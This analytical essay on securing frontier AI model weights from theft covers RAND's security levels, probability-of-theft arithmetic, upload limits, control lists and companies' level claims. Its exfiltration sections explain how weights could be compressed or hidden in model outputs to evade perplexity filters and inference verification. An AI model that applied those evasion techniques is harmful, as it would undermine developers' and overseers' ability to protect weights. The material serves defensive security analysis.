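In another dispute in 2026, some experts stressed the need for strong security and others stressed its expense, but most accepted both points. They disagreed about whether a given organisation's insights are worth the disruption, which neither better information nor feasibility scores could settle.

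### Is the precision false?

Each score in RAND's table is a band 20 percentage points wide, which is not precise. RAND calls the scores rough and says that the table does not imply that all the experts agreed. The objection that 190 numbers in a table make guesses look like measurements is therefore unfair to the scores taken one by one. Numbers also have an advantage over words. Two experts who both call an attack "feasible" may have very different chances in mind, and stating a range at least makes the difference visible.

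RAND's general reply is that the levels are "a rough tool for calibrating" the relationship between measures and outcomes. It suggests that companies compare the scores with their own threat models and adjust for what they know privately. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, similarly treats security as a matter of degree in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. He argues that no security is perfect, but each investment improves it by raising the resources an attacker needs, which reduces the number of organisations that could succeed. A rough scale is enough to show a company which direction to move in.

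This is a good answer for SL1 and SL2, where the experts agreed and a score that is off by one point mostly affects cheap measures. It is weaker for SL4 and SL5, where a company may spend years and a great deal of money on a measure because a disputed score was 2 rather than 1. Five of the eight vectors whose defences enter at SL4 were placed there by a score of 2, including side-channel attacks, one of the two vectors that RAND names as especially contentious.

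Nobody can check the scores against a record of real attacks. RAND warns that an analysis based on detected operations would underestimate the strongest attackers. Expert opinion is probably the best evidence available, but without such a record, no one knows how good these experts are at making these estimates.

The charge of false precision therefore applies mainly to what RAND left out of the table. RAND describes the disagreements frankly in the surrounding text, but the table gives scores without ranges or the number of respondents, and readers who copy it lose that explanation. At least some experts gave RAND ranges. If the entry for side-channel attacks by OC4 had read, for example, "2, with answers from 1 to 4", a security team could have seen that the case for an expensive shielded room depends on which experts it believes.

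## Levels compared with probabilities of theft

A security level doesn't give the probability that a model will be stolen in the next year, which a government would want to know when deciding how worried to be about a powerful model. RAND, for example, defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". To turn this into a probability of theft, a reader needs to know how often a single operation succeeds, how many operations the company will face, and over what period.

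RAND's definition of SL4 gives only a rough idea of how often an operation succeeds, because "most" could mean stopping 60 per cent of operations or 99 per cent. At 60 per cent, a system could let through two operations in five and still be at SL4, and it would have a 92 per cent chance of losing its weights to at least one of the first five operations. At 99 per cent, that chance would be 5 per cent.

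### A hundred attempts

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If an operation succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* operations are independent of each other, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance that one operation succeeds | After 5 operations | After 20 operations | After 100 operations |
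|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

According to RAND's definition of SL4, the top cyber-capable nations can run operations of this kind more than 100 times a year. If one state aimed 100 of them in a year at a system that stops 98 per cent, the state would have an 87 per cent chance of getting the weights. To keep the yearly risk at 10 per cent, the system would have to stop about 99.9 per cent.

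However, 100 is the total number of operations a state can carry out against all its targets. A state that directs five of them at one AI company has a 10 per cent chance of success at the same *p*. Outsiders don't know whether the number directed at one company is one or fifty, and it probably depends on how valuable the company's model is. It also depends on other companies' security, because an agency that would accept any good model will try the least secure developer first.

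RAND's feasibility scores can't serve as *p* either, because they rate single attack vectors, whereas *p* is the chance that a whole operation steals the weights from the system.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose that one company in fifty has a flaw that every attacker finds, and the other 49 have no flaws. A single operation against a randomly chosen company then succeeds 2 per cent of the time, as before, but the chance that at least one of 100 operations against that company succeeds is also only 2 per cent, because they all fail if it has no flaw. So the same *p* can lead to a yearly risk of 2 per cent, or of 87 per cent if the attempts are independent. The risk can be higher still if attackers learn from their failures.

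Much of the uncertainty about SL4 and SL5 is of this kind, since RAND's experts disagreed about whether the measures work against states at all. A company can withstand many attempts if the optimists are right, but one or two may be enough for a theft if they are wrong.

### Reading SL5 as a probability

Some people have tried to match the levels to probabilities of theft. In an online forum discussion about plans for very rapid AI progress, one commenter argued that developers would need "state-proof" security, meaning an 80 to 90 per cent chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. The commenter thought that SL5 roughly corresponds to this.

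The commenter's reading of SL5 allows a 10 to 20 per cent risk of theft over two years, which is about 5 to 11 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Over five years, the same yearly risk adds up to between 23 and 43 per cent. These figures are for one attacker. If three states each made such an effort independently, the chance that at least one would succeed within two years would be 27 to 49 per cent.

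RAND's hedged definition gives no probability or time period, so the commenter's version is an interpretation. It is fairly demanding, yet it still allows a risk of theft that many people would find alarming at the top level of a security scale.

A sceptic in the same discussion, who described bitter experience in formal security, replied that fully state-proof security does not exist. The first commenter dropped the word "fully". The sceptic then asked whether "top priority" meant one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall, on a par with its own survival, and said that 80 per cent protection for two years against that was impossible. The first commenter had meant only one of the year's three highest-priority cyberattacks. The sceptic accepted the correction but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file that is in use against such an attacker for two years. The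 sceptic also predicted that no company would adopt measures as strict as SL5's isolated network, and that companies would instead do something weaker and call it equivalent.

Neither of them offered evidence for a particular probability, so we cannot tell from the exchange whether 80 per cent is achievable. But stating a number and a period helped them see that they had different attackers in mind. After clearing this up, they still disagreed about something definite. Two people who both say "SL5" could talk for a long time without noticing either disagreement.

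### How long the copying takes

Some aspects of security can be measured without guessing how skilled the attackers are. The best example is the time it takes to copy the weights out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* starts from the fact that model weights are very large files, much larger than the emails or source code that spies usually want. A company might therefore be able to cap the total amount of data leaving its servers so tightly that an attacker could not get the weights out even with full control of those servers.

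The time needed to copy out a model is the size of its file divided by the amount of data that can leave each day. At 1 gigabyte a day, a 2-terabyte model takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would probably be obsolete.

Thieves can shorten this time by compressing the weights. Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* proposes a quantitative model of how likely such a theft is to succeed. It finds that compression designed for stealing an AI model, rather than running it, could make the weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss, which cuts the time from months to days. In the example above, the time would fall from 2,000 days to 125.

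RAND anticipated part of this problem. It advises companies to assume that a thief copies only 4 bits per weight, and to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. Its examples of limits show how much depends on the details:

- One server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or less than 0.4 per cent of a 1-terabyte model.
- Up to 50 accounts each get 1 gigabyte a month. One account would need 83 years to copy the same model, but all 50 together would need 20 months, and with sixteenfold compression less than six weeks.

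The second case is extreme because it requires an attacker to control all 50 accounts without anybody noticing. Still, both examples come from the same list of SL3 measures, and a reader cannot tell from the level alone which limit a company has chosen.

These examples concern researchers inside the company. Limits on outgoing data are harder to set for servers that answer customers. Rinberg points out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a company can't set its limit below the amount of data it sends to its customers. At his example of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy out a 1-terabyte model in ten days. Compressing the answers before sending them allows a lower limit.

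*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges this difficulty in its comments, where an author called it reasonably likely that a company's normal outgoing data is similar in size to the weights of its best model, and said that the method depends on this. Another commenter calculated how long a theft would take if every user session leaked 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model. It would take 550 months with 10 million sessions a month and five and a half months with a billion, so slow theft is easier when a product has more users.

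Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested checking the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. A language model acts as a filter by measuring how predictable the outgoing text is. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and encoded weights are not, so the company can block the weights and apply a tight limit only to data that bypasses the filter.

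The weakness of this approach is that an attacker can hide data in text that looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a method for detecting this. A language model picks each token partly at random, but if the company fixes the random numbers in advance, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have produced. An attacker who hides data in the answers has to change some tokens, and the trusted server can detect those changes. However, hardware also causes slight variation in answers that nobody has tampered with, so an attacker can still hide a little data in that variation.

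In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this defence left the attacker with less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to hide data in, with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms. For a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, it would extend a covert theft from about one day to more than 200. This is the improvement Rinberg and colleagues mean when they describe their work as moving a system from SL3 towards SL4.

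Their estimate is based on much smaller models than states would want to steal. If the terabyte is the uncompressed size, a thief with sixteenfold compression would also need less than two weeks. An attacker can also choose speed over secrecy. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. The verification might detect this attack, but too late to help. A hard limit on total uploads would slow it down too.

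Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg and his co-authors, one of whom works at the company. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware-enforced limits, so that they hold even if nobody detects the theft. It lets each company set its own limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and it calls for other controls if the model is not much larger than the output the company needs to send.

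Some of RAND's experts considered limits on outgoing data useless. The figures above suggest why reasonable people could disagree. A tiny limit on an internal research server gives very strong protection, even if the attacker compresses the weights. For a popular chatbot, the limit might delay theft by only a few days unless the company also verifies the answers.

Time to theft also accounts only for theft over the internet connection. Karvonen notes that the weights can be taken out physically, for example on a hard drive carried through the front door, and his calculation assumes perfect physical security. A company with a calculated time to theft of 2,000 days could therefore lose its weights sooner if its guards are careless.

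### What the attack costs

Attacker cost, another continuous measure, can show whether a theft is worth attempting. An OC4 operation has a budget of up to $10 million, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A state that would otherwise pay for such training would break even on a $10 million operation with about a one in eight chance of success. Counting the other ingredients a developer needs would make theft even more attractive.

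The cost of an attack is a poor guide to the probability of theft by a state, because states reuse their tools. An exploit for the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop works out to $50,000 per operation if a state uses it ten times. The cost therefore depends on what the attacker has already bought, which the defender can't see. Cost estimates are probably more useful for predicting attacks by criminals, who have to make a profit, than attacks by intelligence agencies.

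### The case against numbers

Counting thefts is the most obvious way to estimate a theft rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted presumably do not meet these criteria.

This record is only weak evidence that the risk of theft is low. If ten companies each guarded valuable weights for three years, and the true risk of theft were 5 per cent per company per year, there would still be a 21 per cent chance that none lost them. At a risk of 10 per cent, the chance would be 4 per cent. A clean record would therefore hardly distinguish a safe industry from one with the risk that the forum commenter accepted for SL5.

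That also assumes that every theft would become public. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. If only one theft in five became public, a 10 per cent yearly risk would produce the same clean record more than half the time. Known thefts of other assets show that the motive exists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. But the rate at which documents are stolen is a poor guide to the rate for files of several terabytes on guarded servers.

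A company could instead test its own defences by trying to steal the weights, which is on RAND's SL4 list. A system that loses its weights to 2 per cent of operations would withstand 150 realistic tests about 5 per cent of the time, so the company would need roughly 150 failed attempts in a row to be fairly confident that its *p* is below 2 per cent. At the full OC4 budget, those tests would cost $1.5 billion. Real tests are far smaller, so they can show that a system is weak but can't show that it stops 98 per cent of state operations.

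AI agents may make such tests cheaper, but someone has to check the agents, because an agent that fails to break in may have met a good defence or may just be bad at breaking in. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) identifies three fundamental classes of vulnerability in current tests of agents on security tasks, and recommends treating those tests with the same suspicion as any other product that is claimed to be secure.

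The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning makes the most sweeping objection in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). It argues that benchmarks, the standard tests that score AI models, don't properly measure even ordinary abilities, because publication contaminates them and they tend to test narrow performance. It cites UC Berkeley research in which eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Security is even harder to measure because it is a property of a whole system. Gary McGraw, one of the institute's founders, told Fortune (2026) that today's benchmarks measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure it is. Schneier recommended the paper as a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

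This argument is about tests of AI models and does not directly address RAND's levels or estimates of weight theft, but it partly applies to them because the security of weights also depends on the whole system. The institute does not call for abandoning measurement. It compares AI security with software security in 1998, and describes how that field moved from trying to break into finished programs towards examining code and design, and then towards standards for how companies develop software. It thinks a similar shift will probably work for AI. Measuring what a company does is closer to RAND's lists than to a probability of theft, so if the argument supports either approach, it supports levels.

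Unlike fires, attackers also adapt to security measures, which makes past rates a poor guide. An agency that finds one way in blocked will look for another, and will try harder once the model is worth more. Any estimated rate therefore goes out of date quickly, though so does a level.

Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West describe how nuclear engineers faced the same question. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which is comparable to the risks of everyday life, and a design target 10,000 times lower. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that experts should quantify the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. They object that AI has no such agreed limits and that companies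 have been setting their own.

Khlaaf and Myers West write about military uses of AI, but the same problem arises with theft, because nobody has agreed whether a 5 per cent yearly risk of losing a given model is tolerable. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights says that the framework helps to work out what it would take to secure a given insight against a given attacker, but leaves the cost-benefit analysis to each organisation.

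### What a decision-maker can do with each

Most of these objections apply to levels as well. Saying that a system "can likely thwart" an intelligence agency is also a claim about probability, and evidence too thin to support "98 per cent" is too thin to support "likely". When the evidence is thin, it is more sensible to give a wide range, such as 1 to 30 per cent, which at least shows how uncertain the estimate is.

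Levels have a practical advantage, though, because they come with lists of security measures. A security team told to reach SL3 can start work immediately, and a regulator can ask whether the model weights are accessible only through a restricted interface. If a regulator instead required a theft risk below 2 per cent a year, the company would have an incentive to underestimate the risk, and nobody could check its calculation.

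Probabilities are more useful than levels for choosing between options. A company can't use a level to decide whether to spend another $10 million on guards or on detecting intruders, or whether a model is too dangerous to train with its current security. Companies make such judgements anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praises Google for explaining its choices of level. For models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from that help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal a model as OC3 groups might. This is an argument about the probability of theft and the resulting harm, but it gives no numbers. If it did, Google would have to state the chance that a stronger group steals the model and passes it on, and readers could question that estimate.

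A company can combine the two approaches by using levels to decide what to build and probabilities to estimate how much that helps. Suppose a company at SL4 faces 100 operations a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of taking over the servers that hold the weights, and has a 30 per cent chance of noticing intruders in any month they are inside. If copying the weights takes a day, the company almost never catches the intruders in time, and its yearly risk of theft is about 86 per cent. If verification and upload limits stretch the copying to 200 days, it catches about nine in ten intruders, and the yearly risk falls to about 17 per cent.

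These inputs are invented except the copying times, which come from the estimate by Rinberg and colleagues. The calculation shows how much detection matters. If the company has only a 5 per cent chance per month of noticing intruders, the yearly risk stays at about 76 per cent despite the slow copying. RAND's remark that advanced intrusions usually last for years suggests that this lower figure may be more realistic when the intruder is a state. A company that has just installed upload limits should therefore probably spend next on detection, although the SL4 list includes both measures without ranking them.

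A company could publish such an estimate alongside its level, with the date, the class of attacker, the assumed number of attempts and the minimum copying time. If it wanted to keep some of these numbers from attackers, an outside evaluator with access could check them and publish only the range.

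## Control lists and the risk of box-ticking

The lists of measures that come with the levels help only if completing them makes theft less likely. The usual worry is box-ticking, where a company does what each item literally requires but becomes barely harder to steal from.

### From a goal to a list

Before a security team can implement a goal such as "a system that can likely thwart a criminal syndicate", someone has to work out how the syndicate might attack, choose measures against each method, and describe the measures precisely enough for an auditor to check them. These steps can leave out part of the goal.

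Software updates are a simple example. Attackers often exploit flaws that the vendor has already fixed, because many customers are slow to install the fix. RAND therefore sets deadlines for updates. At SL1, a company normally has two weeks to update its devices. At SL2, it has seven days for personal devices and 21 for production systems. At SL3, it has two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven on production systems. An auditor can easily check whether a company meets these deadlines. But a company that is on schedule at SL3 can still lose a production system to an attacker who has a working exploit on the third day, and the deadlines don't protect a server that everyone has forgotten.

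Limits on access to the weights are harder to specify. At SL3, authorised staff may use the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. RAND warns that leaving out a copying function is not enough, because an engineer who can look up a single weight can repeat the request until she has all of them. An auditor who only confirmed that the interface exists would miss this. RAND therefore wants the security team to review each interface and certify that it is hard to abuse, which brings back some of the judgement that a list is supposed to replace.

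Some items are easy to count but don't measure security well. At SL3, RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 4,000 employees would need 200, but it could meet that requirement with mediocre people. Other items are controversial. The SL3 list includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, but many experts believe that honeypots don't work.

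An item can also require compliance with another standard. At SL4, all software has to meet level 3 of SLSA, a specification for showing where software came from. RAND calls SLSA "far from a guarantee" and points out that a program can meet it while relying on components that don't, so the company has to check all the components as well.

### Flexible and prescriptive frameworks

RAND sees risks in both flexible and prescriptive frameworks. A company can follow an overly flexible framework and remain insecure because the instructions are not concrete enough. An overly prescriptive framework can shift a company's attention from its own needs to a predefined set of requirements.

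How prescriptive a standard should be depends on how similar its users are. A general framework such as NIST's has to serve organisations as different as hospitals and banks, while a standard for one kind of system, such as FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic modules, can be more specific. RAND places its own lists nearer the prescriptive end, which is reasonable because few companies develop frontier models and they all have to guard very large files that are in constant use. But their needs still differ. RAND considered five environments, from training to "on-premises deployment", in which another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Only developers that allow this have to worry about their customers' security.

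RAND did not intend its 2024 lists as a compliance regime, but it has since proposed a standardised framework for one level. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

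This is much more detailed than the 2024 tables, which contain a little over 100 measures for SL1 to SL3 together, although a few of these stand for whole standards. The set of attacks has changed too. In 2024, only 29 of the 38 vectors scored above 1 for OC3 attackers, so RAND must have revised the vectors, the scores or the way it selects them.

A detailed control list has clear benefits. Two auditors are more likely to agree if they check the same 262 controls than if they each judge whether a company could stop a crime syndicate. Many security professionals already know SP 800-53, so a company can presumably hire people who have worked with similar controls.

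The drawback of starting from a general catalogue is that it was not written for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, to find where their assumptions about system architecture and points of enforcement do not hold for AI. RAND's adaptation should fix some of these problems, but how many depends on the wording of individual controls.

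A long list also takes up a security team's time. To finish 262 controls in six to 12 months, a company would have to complete between five and ten a week. If it has the two dozen security staff that RAND suggested in 2024, each would be responsible for about 11 controls. That leaves less time for threats peculiar to the company, such as a badly secured office it has just acquired. The burden is lighter for companies that start with good basic security. Many of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought organisations had already put many of the measures in place, especially those for the lower levels.

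RAND does not always prescribe controls. Its 2026 report on algorithmic insights calls its framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". Research know-how is spread across people and documents, so a detailed list of controls that fits every company is probably harder to write for know-how than for model weights. By contrast, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attempts a detailed list for the top level.

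### The weakest link

Attack vectors are alternative routes to the weights, and RAND writes that, in most cases, vulnerability to a single vector can compromise an organisation's security. It adds that extra investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another". For example, a company can spend millions on preventing hackers from running unauthorised code, but this won't stop someone who walks into the data centre or bribes an engineer.

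The percentage of completed controls is a poor measure of protection. Two companies could each have 249 of the 262 controls in place, or 95 per cent. At one, the 13 missing controls are scattered across the list and each only backs up another control that works, so the company may be almost as secure as if it had finished the list. At the other, the missing controls are the ones that would stop an employee from copying the weights, so it is defenceless against any dishonest employee with the right access.

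The second company's 249 controls still stop hackers who have no employee to help them, and a thief who gets through the gap may face other obstacles before reaching the weights. It would be more accurate to say that a 95 per cent complete list can mean no protection against an attacker who can find and use the gap, and the strongest attackers have the most time to look for it.

The weakest link also affects which controls a company should implement first. Suppose there are four routes to the weights, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, and the attacker will pick the best one. If the company closes three routes, the attacker takes the fourth and still has a 40 per cent chance. If it uses the same effort to halve the chance for all four, the attacker has a 20 per cent chance. A company that is halfway through RAND's 262 controls is therefore probably better off with moderate protection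 against all 31 vectors than with excellent protection against 15 of them, but a count of completed controls would not show the difference.

### Layers and shared weaknesses

A company can make up for imperfect measures by placing several of them along the same route, so that a thief has to get through all of them. This is why RAND asks for independent security layers from SL3 upwards, defined as layers that the company believes would each remain secure even if all the others failed completely.

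Independence matters because it determines how the probabilities combine. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer. (This figure and the next are invented.) If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.3 multiplied by itself once for each additional layer. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared weakness opens every layer at once. With *n* layers, the total chance is then:

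0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^*n*

| Level | Layers | Chance of a breach if the layers are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 9% | 14% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

If the layers are independent, going from four to eight makes a breach more than 100 times less likely. With the shared weakness, the same change reduces the risk only from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent. A company with four layers would reduce its risk more by halving the chance of a shared weakness, which would bring it down to about 3.3 per cent.

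Security layers often share weaknesses. The same administrator may be able to change the settings of every layer, all the layers may run on the same operating system, or one contractor may maintain them all. A company could truthfully report using eight products from eight vendors even if the security of all eight depends on one person's password.

RAND's definition is meant to exclude such cases, and reviewers have to test each layer separately. If one layer fails, RAND counts this as a failure of the whole system's security. Under this rule, a system with eight layers that each had a 30 per cent chance of failing a realistic test would fail 94 per cent of the time. So a company can't pass by adding weak layers, and the rule leaves some margin in case the layers are not fully independent.

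Testing each layer separately can still miss a shared weakness that no defender knows about. Every layer would pass, and a state that knew of the flaw could get through all of them. This is a serious problem for RAND's argument that companies need more layers because states hold many zero-days, since extra layers don't help against a zero-day in something they all rely on.

The best remedy is to use layers that differ in kind, as some of the SL4 measures do. RAND suggests limiting how fast data can leave with low-bandwidth cables, which would still work if an attacker took over every computer in the building. It also wants interfaces to the weights to run on specialised hardware that can't execute arbitrary programs. A few such measures are probably worth more than several extra security programs, although they may count as the same number of layers.

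### The Windows 2000 certificate

Computer security has long had graded certificates, and critics have accused them of rewarding paperwork. The best-known example is the Common Criteria, a security evaluation scheme that gives software and other products an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7. Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received EAL4, and it heavily promoted the result, according to RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003).

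The most quoted response was *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University. He explained that the level indicates only how confident a buyer can be that the product meets a given set of requirements, which are listed in a separate document called a protection profile. In his example, a program that very reliably paints the screen red could get EAL4, but it would be useless to a customer who needs the screen painted black.

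Shapiro had two objections to the Windows certificate:

- **The requirements were weak.** Microsoft had chosen a profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faces only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. He summarised this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet or use email. He conceded that it was the most complete profile available for operating systems at the time.
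- **The evaluation checked documents, not software.** He compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. He claimed that evaluators did not have to examine the software at all.

The second objection goes too far. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, quotes the official methodology, which requires evaluators at EAL4 to examine a sample of the code, test some of the security functions themselves, look for vulnerabilities and visit the developers' site. However, the vulnerability analysis only has to show that the product resists attackers with low attack potential. Jarvis agrees with Shapiro that the protection profile, whose requirements go back to 1985, was not enough for a computer connected to the internet. He blames people who compare products by their levels alone without reading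 what the evaluators tested.

The argument resumed in 2005, when several versions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 received EAL4+. Microsoft's Steve Lipner called the certificates significant proof of the company's commitment to secure software. Schneier (2005), in *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, asked whether they instead showed that EAL4+ was not worth much. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) noted that many of the requirements concerned audit records, user authorisation and the vendor's documentation, which is probably not what people think of when they hear that a product is secure.

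Some people who worked with the Common Criteria had lost confidence in it by the time Route Fifty published *Under attack* (2007). In that article, the director of product certification at the security company Symantec said, "We're just going through the motions." According to the article, vendors and security specialists agreed that the scheme had not made software on government systems more secure. This is opinion, not measurement, but a certification director had little reason to belittle his own work. Even Shapiro, a prominent critic, told Route Fifty that "the scheme itself is sound", so he thought the problem was how people used it.

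RAND's scale avoids part of the problem. An EAL measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, and buyers have to look elsewhere to learn which attackers its requirements were written for. A RAND level is defined by the attackers it is meant to stop, so a company can't reach the goal of SL3 by assuming that all its employees are friendly.

But RAND's scale has nothing that corresponds to the EAL. Two companies could both report that they have finished the SL3 list, one because its own managers said so and the other because outside inspectors spent months checking. Neither report would prove that the company had met SL3, and the number doesn't show how well anyone has checked.

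The incentives may also become similar. Jarvis describes a US policy from January 2000 that required products handling national security information to undergo a Common Criteria evaluation. A company that needs a certificate to make a sale has a reason to choose the easiest requirements the customer will accept. RAND's lists have been voluntary, so companies have had less reason to game them, but this would change if customers or governments began requiring a level.

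### Why use lists at all

The main argument for lists is that a company writing its own plan will forget some attacks and leave out others it has never heard of. RAND mentions, for example, a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It also thinks many companies may not be considering the eight vectors whose defences first appear at SL4 or above. A company that works through the list at least has to decide what to do about each of them. An outsider can also ask which controls are missing and why, which is more useful than asking whether the company takes security seriously.

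Better-worded controls can prevent some box-ticking. At SL3, RAND wants companies to enforce their policies through software wherever possible, rather than through instructions to staff. Disabling USB ports, for example, stops people from plugging in unknown devices, whereas a written rule against it can satisfy an auditor who reads the rulebook even if staff ignore it. RAND illustrates the risk of relying on instructions with the millions of emails that people meant to send to US military addresses, which end in .mil, but sent to Malian addresses, which end in .ml.

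The strongest reply is that the lists include attempts to break in. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review the system and try to penetrate it before the company considers it secure. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite external team to attack the company at its own request. The team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, employee credentials to test what an insider could do, and any other access that would help it test another part of the system. At SL4, the company also runs software inside the protected system that constantly tries to send itself out, and a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to remove them.

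A company can't pass these tests with paperwork alone. If it has finished every other item on the list but the red team copies the weights in a week, everyone involved knows that those items were not enough. The Windows evaluation was very different, because its evaluators only had to rule out weak attackers.

Red-teaming can become a formality too. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it two weeks, and forbid it to approach employees or touch production systems. RAND's conditions about access and funding would rule out much of this, but RAND sets no minimum budget, and "elite" and "substantial" are open to interpretation. So a company that describes what its red team was allowed to do, how far the team got and what the company fixed afterwards gives better evidence than one that reports only that it completed the list.

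## What companies mean when they claim a level

A company that has implemented part of a control list will eventually tell outsiders how secure it is. Critics often suspect level inflation, in which a company claims a higher level, or meets a required one, without a matching gain in protection. To prove it, they must know both what the company claimed and how well it protects its weights. Companies publish their claims but keep most details of their security secret, so critics can much more easily show that a claim is vague than that it is inflated.

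### Sharing RAND's goals but not its measures

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for some models and "SL 4" for the riskiest. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that assesses AI companies' safety plans, SL4 applies roughly when humans have almost no part in AI research, and SL3 applies to slightly less capable systems. Google ties the numbers to RAND's goals and principles in a footnote, so it could in theory claim to have met the goal of SL4 after doing much less than RAND's experts thought necessary.

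A company as large as Google may have better security measures than RAND's examples. But AI Lab Watch objects that Google gives no details of its plans and has no mechanism to hold it to them.

Google also calls its levels "recommendations for the industry collectively", and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. It argues that one company's security protects society only if the others provide similar protection. This makes sense for some threats, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon can steal from the least secure developer whose model is good enough. The argument is weaker if Google's model is well ahead of the others, because a thief couldn't get an equivalent model elsewhere.

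A company that recommends SL4 for a future model may be at SL2 today. Google's wording is therefore vague, but it is not inflation, since Google has not announced reaching a higher level.

OpenAI's "High" security standard is even harder to place on RAND's scale, because OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers it should stop. AI Lab Watch guesses from the standard's themes that it amounts to SL2 or slightly better, but nobody outside the company can check this.

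The law may encourage vague claims. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. What counts as a violation is still unclear. But a company that promised every item on RAND's SL4 list would risk many possible violations, while one that promised "general alignment" would risk almost none.

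### Leaving out some of the insiders

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). The ASL-3 Security Standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees, much like RAND's OC3. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing.

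In May 2025 Anthropic rewrote the footnote about employees. The table compares the policy that Anthropic adopted on 31 March 2025 with the one that Anthropic adopted on 14 May:

| Who steals the weights | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| An employee who has such access or can request it, acting alone | Covered, as part of "most insider risk" | Not covered |
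| An employee working for a state | Not covered if "highly sophisticated" | Not covered |

The list of attackers and the other security requirements stayed the same. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that theft accounts for little of the risk that ASL-3 addresses. One danger was that a model would help amateurs make biological or similar weapons. The other was that it could do the work of a junior AI researcher, a danger that Anthropic thought did not depend on anyone stealing the model.

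There are three objections to this argument:

- **The exclusion covers the most dangerous employees.** An employee with no access to the relevant systems is closer to an outsider with a door pass than to the insiders in RAND's OC3. So a company could meet the May version of ASL-3 and still fall short of the goal of SL3.
- **Outsiders can use insiders' accounts.** AI Lab Watch argues that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many hackers, who can take over an insider's account. This is often true, but not always. For example, a login that requires a company laptop and a physical key can stop a hacker who has stolen a password, but not the employee who holds both.
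- **The thief may not be the person who uses the model.** Anthropic left hostile states out partly because it expected to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. But a disgruntled employee could publish the weights, which would give them to the amateurs whom the standard was meant to stop.

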